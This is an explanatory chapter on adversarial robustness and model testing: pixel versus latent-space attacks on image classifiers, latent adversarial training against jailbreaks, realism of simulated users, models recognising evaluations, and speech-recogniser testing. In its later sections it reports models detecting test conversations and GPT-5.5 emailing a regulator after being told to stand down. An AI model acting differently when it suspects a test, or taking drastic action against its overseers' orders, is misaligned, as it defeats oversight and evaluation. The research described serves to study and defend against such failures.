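The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. The program can't try every image in the ball, so it approximates the maximum by projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps per image. Each step moves every colour value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then limits the total change to 8 levels. A training step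 therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The two balls contain quite different images. Moving a white stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 255, about 32 times the limit, so $S_{\text{data}}$ contains no noticeably shifted or slanted digits. It does contain faint noise patterns, which a decoder trained on clean digits can hardly produce. Training on the data-space ball therefore protects against sensor noise and attackers who alter pixels, while training on the latent ball protects against variation the generator has learned, such as a bolder stroke, provided the decoded image keeps its class.

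### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked how the two kinds of robustness relate to ordinary accuracy. They needed a dataset whose manifold they knew, so they built one from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, using a program that randomly shifts, slants, scales and rotates each letter. The settings of these transformations serve as an exact latent space. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate generator, a combination of VAE and GAN, for each class. Using separate generators was meant to keep the labels right, since a generator trained only on 5s should draw only 5s.

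Stutz and colleagues first took 4,377 images of letters that the pixel attack had altered successfully, and looked for the nearest point to each on the known manifold. That point was almost always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They attribute this to training. If a network's loss is close to zero everywhere along the manifold, moving along it changes the loss little, so the direction in which the loss rises fastest must point away from it.

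Latent changes could also fool the networks, though less easily. These changes had a visible meaning, such as removing the tail of an 8.

The main experiment varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. More data lowered both the test error and the latent attack's success rate. The pixel attack's success rate hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation. An on-manifold adversarial example could have occurred as a real input, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error on an input that the test set didn't contain.

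If so, training on the latent ball should improve accuracy on new data. It did for the letters, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller for handwritten characters and mostly disappeared for clothing, where the generators were poorer. Searching over shifts, slants, scales and rotations of the real images restored the gain. This search uses direct editing as adversarial training, and it also did better than choosing the same edits at random.

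When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, accuracy fell slightly below that of normal training, even though they had cut the latent ball's radius from 0.3 to 0.1. Some of the decoded images had crossed into another class. A developer who uses a single VAE for all ten digits may well have the same problem.

Training on the data-space ball made the task harder, because the networks had to learn noise patterns as well as letters. They needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that a network can be both robust and accurate if it has enough data.

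### Later evidence on the two balls

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on inputs from the pixel ball, the latent ball or both, and tested each network against both attacks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, under the pixel attack and under the latent attack.

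| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 / 3.9 / 10.7 | 91.8 / 5.4 / 3.4 | 74.7 / 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Data-space ball | 98.7 / 95.5 / 15.5 | 80.7 / 50.2 / 8.5 | 73.3 / 38.9 / 7.2 |
| Latent ball | 98.6 / 2.1 / 96.8 | 78.9 / 3.2 / 26.7 | 78.1 / 0.0 / 27.5 |
| Both | 98.5 / 95.7 / 96.0 | 79.2 / 49.8 / 28.5 | 78.0 / 37.9 / 20.5 |

Training on inputs from only one ball gave little or no protection against the other attack, while training on inputs from both protected against both attacks. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) traces the combined approach to Lin and co-authors (2020).

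The table also qualifies the claim about generalisation. The ordinary MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of the unaltered test digits but only 10.7% under the latent attack. Test error is an average over inputs, while an attack searches for the worst input nearby, so the two error rates can rise and fall together and still differ greatly. Suppose misclassified images fill 1% of the latent ball around every seed. A random image from the ball then causes an error 1% of the time, but a search that tries 100 independent random points finds an error for about 63% of the seeds, since $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$.

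Latent training doesn't always improve accuracy either. Xiao and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10. They took their ImageNet settings from Lin and co-authors, who had used pictures that a StyleGAN could reproduce exactly. That would fit what Stutz and colleagues found, which is that the gain depends on the generator.

Oddly, on MNIST, the network trained on the latent ball reached 99.7% accuracy under a weaker, single-step latent attack, which is higher than its accuracy on the real digits. The generated digits must have been easier than real ones, perhaps because a generator told which digit to draw produces very typical examples. Good results on such images are weak evidence of how the network handles corner cases.

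A small latent step can change many pixels, so the two attacks in the table differ in strength. To compare them at equal strength, Xiao and colleagues limited the size of the pixel change and allowed it only in certain directions. The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12% when it used the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and to 22% when it used the 500 in which they vary least. This counts against the idea that leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a network. But the 500 directions of most variation form a flat space, and the manifold is probably curved, so images altered in those directions may have left it anyway.

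Recent work still shows this gap in protection. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), an attack that changes the latent vectors of a diffusion model reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained networks to 15.5%, and to 5.5% with a longer search and extra guidance. We would need human labels to know how many of these errors are usable failures.

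Latent changes also worked better than pixel changes in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-generated images. Adversarial training with pixel changes raised the detector's average accuracy on new data above its 79.2% baseline, but training with changes to a diffusion model's starting noise raised it much more. This task suits latent changes unusually well because the decoder's traces, which are a nuisance in a digit test, are part of what the detector has to learn.

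### Generated images in robust training

A generator can supply extra data for adversarial training. Developers treat the generated images like real training images and search the data-space ball around each one. The generator widens the range of seeds, and direct editing turns them into adversarial examples. Gowal and co-authors showed in 2021 that large generated sets make CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust, and such sets soon grew to as many as 50 million images. In 2023, Wang and co-authors found that better generators, as measured by the FID, improve robustness more. Their best network correctly classified 70.69% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

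Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the gain depends on network size and the number and quality of the images, using seven generator settings with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Extra data is less worthwhile when the images are poor. With ten times the computing power and the worst images, it is best to enlarge the dataset 1.9 times and the network 5.4 times. With images from a good generator, the best factors are 2.7 for the dataset and 3.6 for the network.

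Their best network, trained on 500 million samples with about seven generated images for each real one, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, more than Wang and co-authors had achieved using both real and generated images. In DeVries and Taylor's experiments, by contrast, decoded images did harm. The most likely reason for the difference is that the newer generators are much better.

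RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, doesn't show much progress since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its entries, the newest of which date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on the unaltered images, which is 5.9 percentage points higher. Across all 98 networks in this category, the average gap to the best ordinary network was 12 points. The average gap to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design was 7.6 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much the training itself lowers accuracy.

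### Attacked images that people misread

Limiting an attack to changes of 8 levels per colour value doesn't always preserve the image's label. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, so most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

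Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people averaged about 64% on the attacked images and about 25 points more on the unaltered ones, so the attack clearly made the images harder to recognise. If they had correctly identified every image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas independently predict that training with unlimited perfect data would level off near 90%. Reaching even that level would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

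The panel was small and not very independent, since it consisted of three people from the research team. The network had also misclassified 632 of the test images before any attack, and some of those may already have been ambiguous. But even a much smaller number of invalid images would matter for training. In preliminary checks, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can produce invalid images too. When an altered image of a horse looks like a deer, adversarial training still teaches the network to label it "horse".

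This problem is especially common with robust networks. Meaningless noise can fool a weak network, but an attack on a robust one often has to change what the picture shows. Testers therefore have a greater need for people to check the failures as a model becomes more robust.

### Repairing a model and testing it again

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) finds a classifier's errors and then trains the classifier to correct them. It adds noise to the latent vectors of a VAE, keeps the decoded images that the classifier gets wrong and groups them by their position in latent space. People label a sample from each group, and the classifier then trains further on images from the groups together with the original data. One group for an MNIST classifier consisted of thin 6s that it classified as 1s. Labelling whole groups takes much less work than labelling every image, but if a group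 contains both 6s and 1s, a single label will be wrong for part of it, so it is safer to drop groups on which people disagree.

A repair by hand can follow much the same steps. In the earlier example, people recognised 250 of the 300 generated sevens. If 30 of the other 50 are clear 1s or 9s and 20 are unreadable, the developers relabel the 30 and discard the 20. They keep the sevens that the model already classifies correctly, because a set made only of failures would misrepresent thick, slanted sevens. They also keep all variants of one seed together, in either the training set or the later test.

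The developers then have to add the new images to the training set in sensible proportions. MNIST has 60,000 training images, roughly a tenth of them sevens. Adding 6,000 thick, slanted sevens would raise the share of sevens to about 18%, and the network would start to label doubtful images as "7" more often. It could also learn that a thick slanted stroke, or the decoder's slight blur, means "7". To prevent both problems, the developers can add thick, slanted examples of all ten digits from the same generator.

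Researchers who retrain a network on the generated images should also train a control network in the same way but without those images. The search found failures of one particular network, and a network with a different random initialization would classify some of them correctly anyway. If the control classifies 8 of 20 old failures correctly and the retrained network classifies 17 correctly, the new images account for about nine of the corrections.

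The network has trained on the old failures, so they can't show whether the repair works on other inputs. To test that, the developers need new thick, slanted sevens, made with a different generator or by editing real sevens directly. If the failure rate falls from 8% to 1% on new images from the original generator, but only from 8% to 7% on images from another one, the network has mostly learned the peculiarities of the original generator.

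The last test is best done by giving both networks the same real digits and counting only those that exactly one network gets right. If the repaired network corrects 14 of the control's errors on thick, slanted sevens and makes 4 new ones, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time by chance if the networks were equally accurate on these digits. The developers should make the same comparison on the ordinary test set, where a small loss on common digits could outweigh the gain. At the earlier share of 20 thick, slanted sevens in 10,000 digits, lowering their failure rate from 8% to 2% prevents 1.2 errors per 10,000, so two new errors among the other 9,980 digits would more than cancel the gain.

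## Applying both routes to language and speech models

A tester can slant an image of a seven by one more degree, but cannot change a sentence by a similarly small amount. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the smallest possible edit is to add, remove or replace one of them. Even an edit that small can reverse the meaning, as when "Take the tablets with food" becomes "Take the tablets without food". Yet "Eat something when you have your pills" means much the same as the first sentence and shares no words with it. So the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed.

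The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and vectors can be averaged. But a typical vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 tokens in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a point between the embeddings of "seven" and "one" almost never matches any token. The tester could replace the point with the nearest token, as LATTE does with its codes, but this will often give back one of the two original words, so the tester ends up swapping words rather than moving gradually between them.

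### Writing the variants as text

The oldest direct method is to fill in templates. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) applied it to tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The template "The [noun] was [adjective]" produces 300 sentences from 20 nouns and 15 adjectives. CheckList also includes metamorphic checks, in which swapping one city for another should leave the answer unchanged and adding a complaint shouldn't make it more positive. The tester knows exactly which words have changed, but the sentences are monotonous and cover only the phrasings that someone thought of.

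Paraphrasing gives more varied wording but is easier to get wrong, because a paraphrase can drop a detail such as "for a six-year-old" and change the question. As with images, people should check a sample of the paraphrases.

Testers now often give a language model a list of features and have it write the whole test case. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which an auditor model tests another model. The auditor receives a short instruction about what to test, invents a scenario, and simulates the user and any software that the tested model calls. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such instructions.

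The writing model can also make a case harder until it causes a failure. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a model plans a scenario from a category and a persona, and a leading model attempts it. If the attempt succeeds, the planner adds a complication, such as a time limit or a required order of steps. After human review, the scenario stays in the test only if at least one leading model scores 70% or less and at least one scores 100%. The first condition selects for failures, as the image searches do, and the second is a useful check on validity because it shows that the task can be completed.

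### One request in twelve versions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot's medical answers depend on who is asking. The tester asks how many 500-milligram paracetamol tablets a healthy adult can take in 24 hours, for which the usual limit is eight. The tester writes the question in two dialects, with and without "I need to know right now", and with either no stated profession, "I'm a nurse" or "I'm a builder", which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions. The answers need not be identical.

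| Feature | Must stay the same | May change | Would make it a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | the limit of eight | the wording of the reply | a dialect word that changes the amount or the time |
| Urgency | the limit of eight | length, and a question about whether someone is unwell | "He's already had twelve" |
| Profession | the limit of eight | the amount of technical detail | "My patient has liver disease" |

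Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even when the request is the same. The tester therefore has to send each version many times and compare how often the answers are correct. If the chatbot gives the right limit in 96 of 100 answers to one dialect and 85 of 100 to the other, the difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. That is good evidence of a difference between these two wordings, but the tester needs to try many other questions before attributing it to the dialect.

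If a language model wrote the dialect versions, it may also have made them more casual or added spelling mistakes. A speaker of the dialect should check them. An equally casual version in the standard dialect would show whether casualness alone lowers the rate.

### A sentence from a vector, or no sentence at all

Interpolation in latent space can mean two things for text. In the first, the tester interpolates between the vectors of two sentences and decodes the result, as with images. Bowman and co-authors did this in 2016 with a VAE trained on sentences. A path from "the flight was late" to "the food was cold" might pass through "the food was late". The decoder always returns tokens, so a person can read the result and judge whether it is valid.

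The decoded text still changes in jumps along the path, because many neighbouring vectors decode to the same sentence. A tester who narrows down the point where the model's answer flips ends up with two different sentences, one on each side, and has to check whether the right answer changed between them.

The second method changes the hidden states of the model under test, meaning the vectors that its layers pass on while it processes a prompt. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds a random vector of controlled size at one layer and lets the remaining layers finish the answer. If $f$ stands for the layers up to that point and $g$ for the rest, the model normally computes $g(f(x))$ for a prompt $x$. With the change $\delta$, it computes

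$$g\big(f(x)+\delta\big).$$

If adding $\delta$ to the hidden state $f(x)$ produces a harmful answer, the tester has a vector that causes the failure but no prompt that does. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so they produce finitely many hidden states, and $f(x)+\delta$ is almost certainly not one of them. Users may therefore be unable to cause the failure by typing.

The finding can still be useful. Small changes in a hidden state usually have little effect on the output, so a prompt that leads close to $f(x)+\delta$ may well cause the same failure. The tester can search for tokens that bring the hidden states as close as possible, then run the resulting prompt normally. Until a prompt causes the failure, the tester has learned something about the network's internals but doesn't have a usable failure, because there is no input to judge.

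### Latent adversarial training

Developers can also train a model to withstand such changes. Ordinary adversarial training needs the worst input near each example, and finding it among discrete tokens takes a slow search. Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for the worst change to the hidden states instead, which is a continuous problem that gradients can solve. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that uses prompts $x$, each with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$:

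$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big)-\mathcal L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ is small when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The program therefore optimizes the change $\delta$ to make the harmless answer unlikely and the harmful one likely, while training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to do the opposite. The program finds each $\delta$ in 16 gradient steps and applies it to the embeddings and at three later layers.

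The main reported benefit of LAT is reduced computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) explains that LAT saves the computation needed to find attacking tokens. In 2024, Sheshadri and co-authors, who introduced the targeted form, reported that a model trained with it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than one trained against discrete attacks, and that the training took orders of magnitude less computation.

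*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) points out that LAT also doesn't need an example of a prompt that triggers the failure. This helps when developers suspect a weakness but can't find a prompt that exposes it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) adds a third argument. Hidden states represent concepts more abstractly than words do, so the change in behaviour may last longer than one learned from particular prompts. The paper trains a model to keep rejecting undesirable personality statements while $\delta$ pushes it to agree. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies LAT to ordinary variation in wording, so that a model answers paraphrases of a request equally well.

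The objection about unreachable states also applies to training, but less strongly. Reporting an unreachable failure raises a false alarm, while training against one only wastes some effort, unless the training also makes the model refuse harmless requests. To guard against this, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* averages the retrained weights with the original ones and tests the result on mathematics and common-sense questions.

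The allowed changes may also leave out the states that real attacks reach. The limit of 6 in the formula is meaningful only relative to the length of the model's hidden vectors. A developer can measure how far known jailbreaks move the hidden states. If the typical distance is 20, a limit of 6 is too small to reach those states. Only tests on real prompts, including jailbreaks not used in training, can show whether LAT has worked.

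### Simulated users are too easy

Decoded sentences and model-written conversations are real inputs, and the sentences are usually fluent. But both can still differ from what people write, which is the form the manifold problem takes for text.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that simulated users write wordier messages with fewer grammatical errors than real users, and are more easily satisfied. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a language model scored 998 real messages and model-written versions of the same messages on how much they resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the model-written versions 2.94. The scores differed most on the pacing of information.

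Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole conversations. They gave 24 simulators the goals of 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and reacted to answers, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, and $M$ is the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

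$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the shares are identical. For coding, the best simulator scored 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users with similar goals. The gaps for writing were mostly larger. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator seemed close to real users, because the conversations shared the same subjects and vocabulary. A tester who checks only the wording could easily miss the difference.

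Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in 165 customer-service tasks. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, cooperate too readily and move on quietly after the agent's mistakes. On an index of similarity to human users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. An unrealistic simulated customer can therefore hide a failure that real customers would encounter, whereas a bad digit input usually makes the model look worse than it is.

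### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also recognise a test conversation as a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. Each model read 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

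Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often a model suspects a test without being asked, assuming that the models answer honestly. The tests included many short exam-style questions, which are easier to recognise than an imitation of a real chat. Differences in which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Comparing tests answered by one model with real conversations answered by another therefore partly measures the difference between the two models.

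Another method uses a linear probe instead of asking the model. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's hidden activations and uses it to sort prompts into two groups. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found similar signals and concluded that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial. However, a probe can pick up a difference in topic or format, so its success doesn't prove that the model treats the prompt as a test.

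Real corner cases can look like tests too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a model two real transcripts and asked which one was real. It tended to pick ordinary coding sessions over chats that contained harmful requests. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), where five people rated each of 100 generated scenarios, edge cases also scored lower for plausibility. Rejecting every conversation that seems artificial would therefore remove some of the cases the tester most needs, much as the image validators rejected readable digits on unusual backgrounds.

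### Making test conversations more realistic

One remedy is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had agreed to share with OpenAI and removed identifying details. They then cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. The detector relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

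Like other methods that stay close to real seeds, this one seldom covers rare cases. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. To test for such failures, a tester still has to invent the conversation.

Kissane and colleagues made invented coding tests more realistic by giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code. They measured realism by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model rates the test as more realistic than a real transcript. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% for coding tests but did not improve for tests of ordinary chat.

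Real materials also didn't help much when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one test, the model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone, rose to 15.0% when the researchers rewrote only the scenario, and reached 19.3% with both changes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that this kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet handle such high-stakes tasks in real use.

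Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spend more computation on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts four versions, and a copy of the model under test criticises each one twice and picks the version most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Because the model under test also judges the final comparison, the gain may partly reflect that model's preferences. This is less of a problem than it was for DAIV, since the aim here is to keep this model from recognising the test.

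The revisions also tended to drift from what the test was meant to examine, the equivalent of a digit changing class. The drift was worst for GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the test's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gains in realism held among the tests that stayed on their subject.

More realistic inputs changed which failures appeared. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and couldn't reach anyone. The realistic versions didn't combine these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that the original tests stated openly, but went along with some that the realistic versions placed inside routine work. The original tests had therefore exaggerated GPT-5.5's weakness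 and missed Sonnet 4.6's. Added realism doesn't always change the result, since Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on a narrower set of coding tests.

### Speech and the missing word check

Small steps are possible again with speech, because a recording is a continuous signal. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, use this in a tool called GATAS. They test Whisper tiny, a small speech recogniser, with sentences spoken by StyleTTS2, a generator that turns text into speech. StyleTTS2 represents each phoneme, or speech sound, as a vector of 512 numbers. GATAS mixes the vector $h_i$ of phoneme $i$ with a random vector $n_i$ of similar average and spread:

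$$h'_i=(1-\kappa_i)\,h_i+\kappa_i\,n_i,\qquad 0\le\kappa_i\le1.$$

The generator then synthesizes the sentence with the same voice and timing. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights $\kappa_i$ and needs only Whisper's transcripts. It looks for weights that change at least half of the content words in the transcript while keeping the audio close to the original, according to an automatic measure of sound quality.

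The researchers compared GATAS with three other methods on 100 sentences. The waveform method runs the same search but mixes the recording itself with noise. SMACK alters features such as rhythm and intonation. PGD also changes the recording directly, using Whisper's gradients. Ten people rated ten clips per method from 1 to 5 on sound quality and on how coherent and meaningful the speech was.

| Method | Transcripts changed | Sound quality | Meaning | Time per clip |
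|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | 4.92 | 4.01 | – |
| GATAS | 98% | 4.81 | 3.86 | 222 s |
| Waveform noise | 99% | 1.24 | 1.33 | 362 s |
| SMACK | 100% | 1.31 | 1.57 | 224 s |
| PGD | 100% | 3.73 | 3.98 | 16 s |

GATAS clearly produced the cleanest audio. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues attribute this to working in latent space, where the generator keeps the speech natural. But PGD works on the waveform and scored about as well as GATAS for meaning, so waveform changes don't have to make speech unintelligible. The waveform search is also a harsh form of direct editing because it adds noise until the transcription fails. A tester would more likely add a little traffic noise or echo.

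The first column counts changed transcripts, not errors. GATAS alters the vectors that carry the phonetic content, so it can change the spoken word. If the first sound of "light" shifts until people hear "night", then "night" is the correct transcript. The listeners' ratings can't rule this out, because nobody asked the listeners to write down what they heard, and a clearly spoken wrong word can still make a coherent sentence.

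A better check would be to have people transcribe the clips without seeing the original text. Suppose a tester raises $\kappa$ for the first sound of "light" in small steps, and Whisper stops transcribing the word as "light" at 0.35, while most listeners still hear it up to 0.60. Only the clips between those two values are usable failures. If listeners stop hearing "light" at a lower $\kappa$ than the one at which Whisper stops transcribing it, the series contains no usable failures. The unaltered synthetic clips serve as the control, as decoded seeds do for images.
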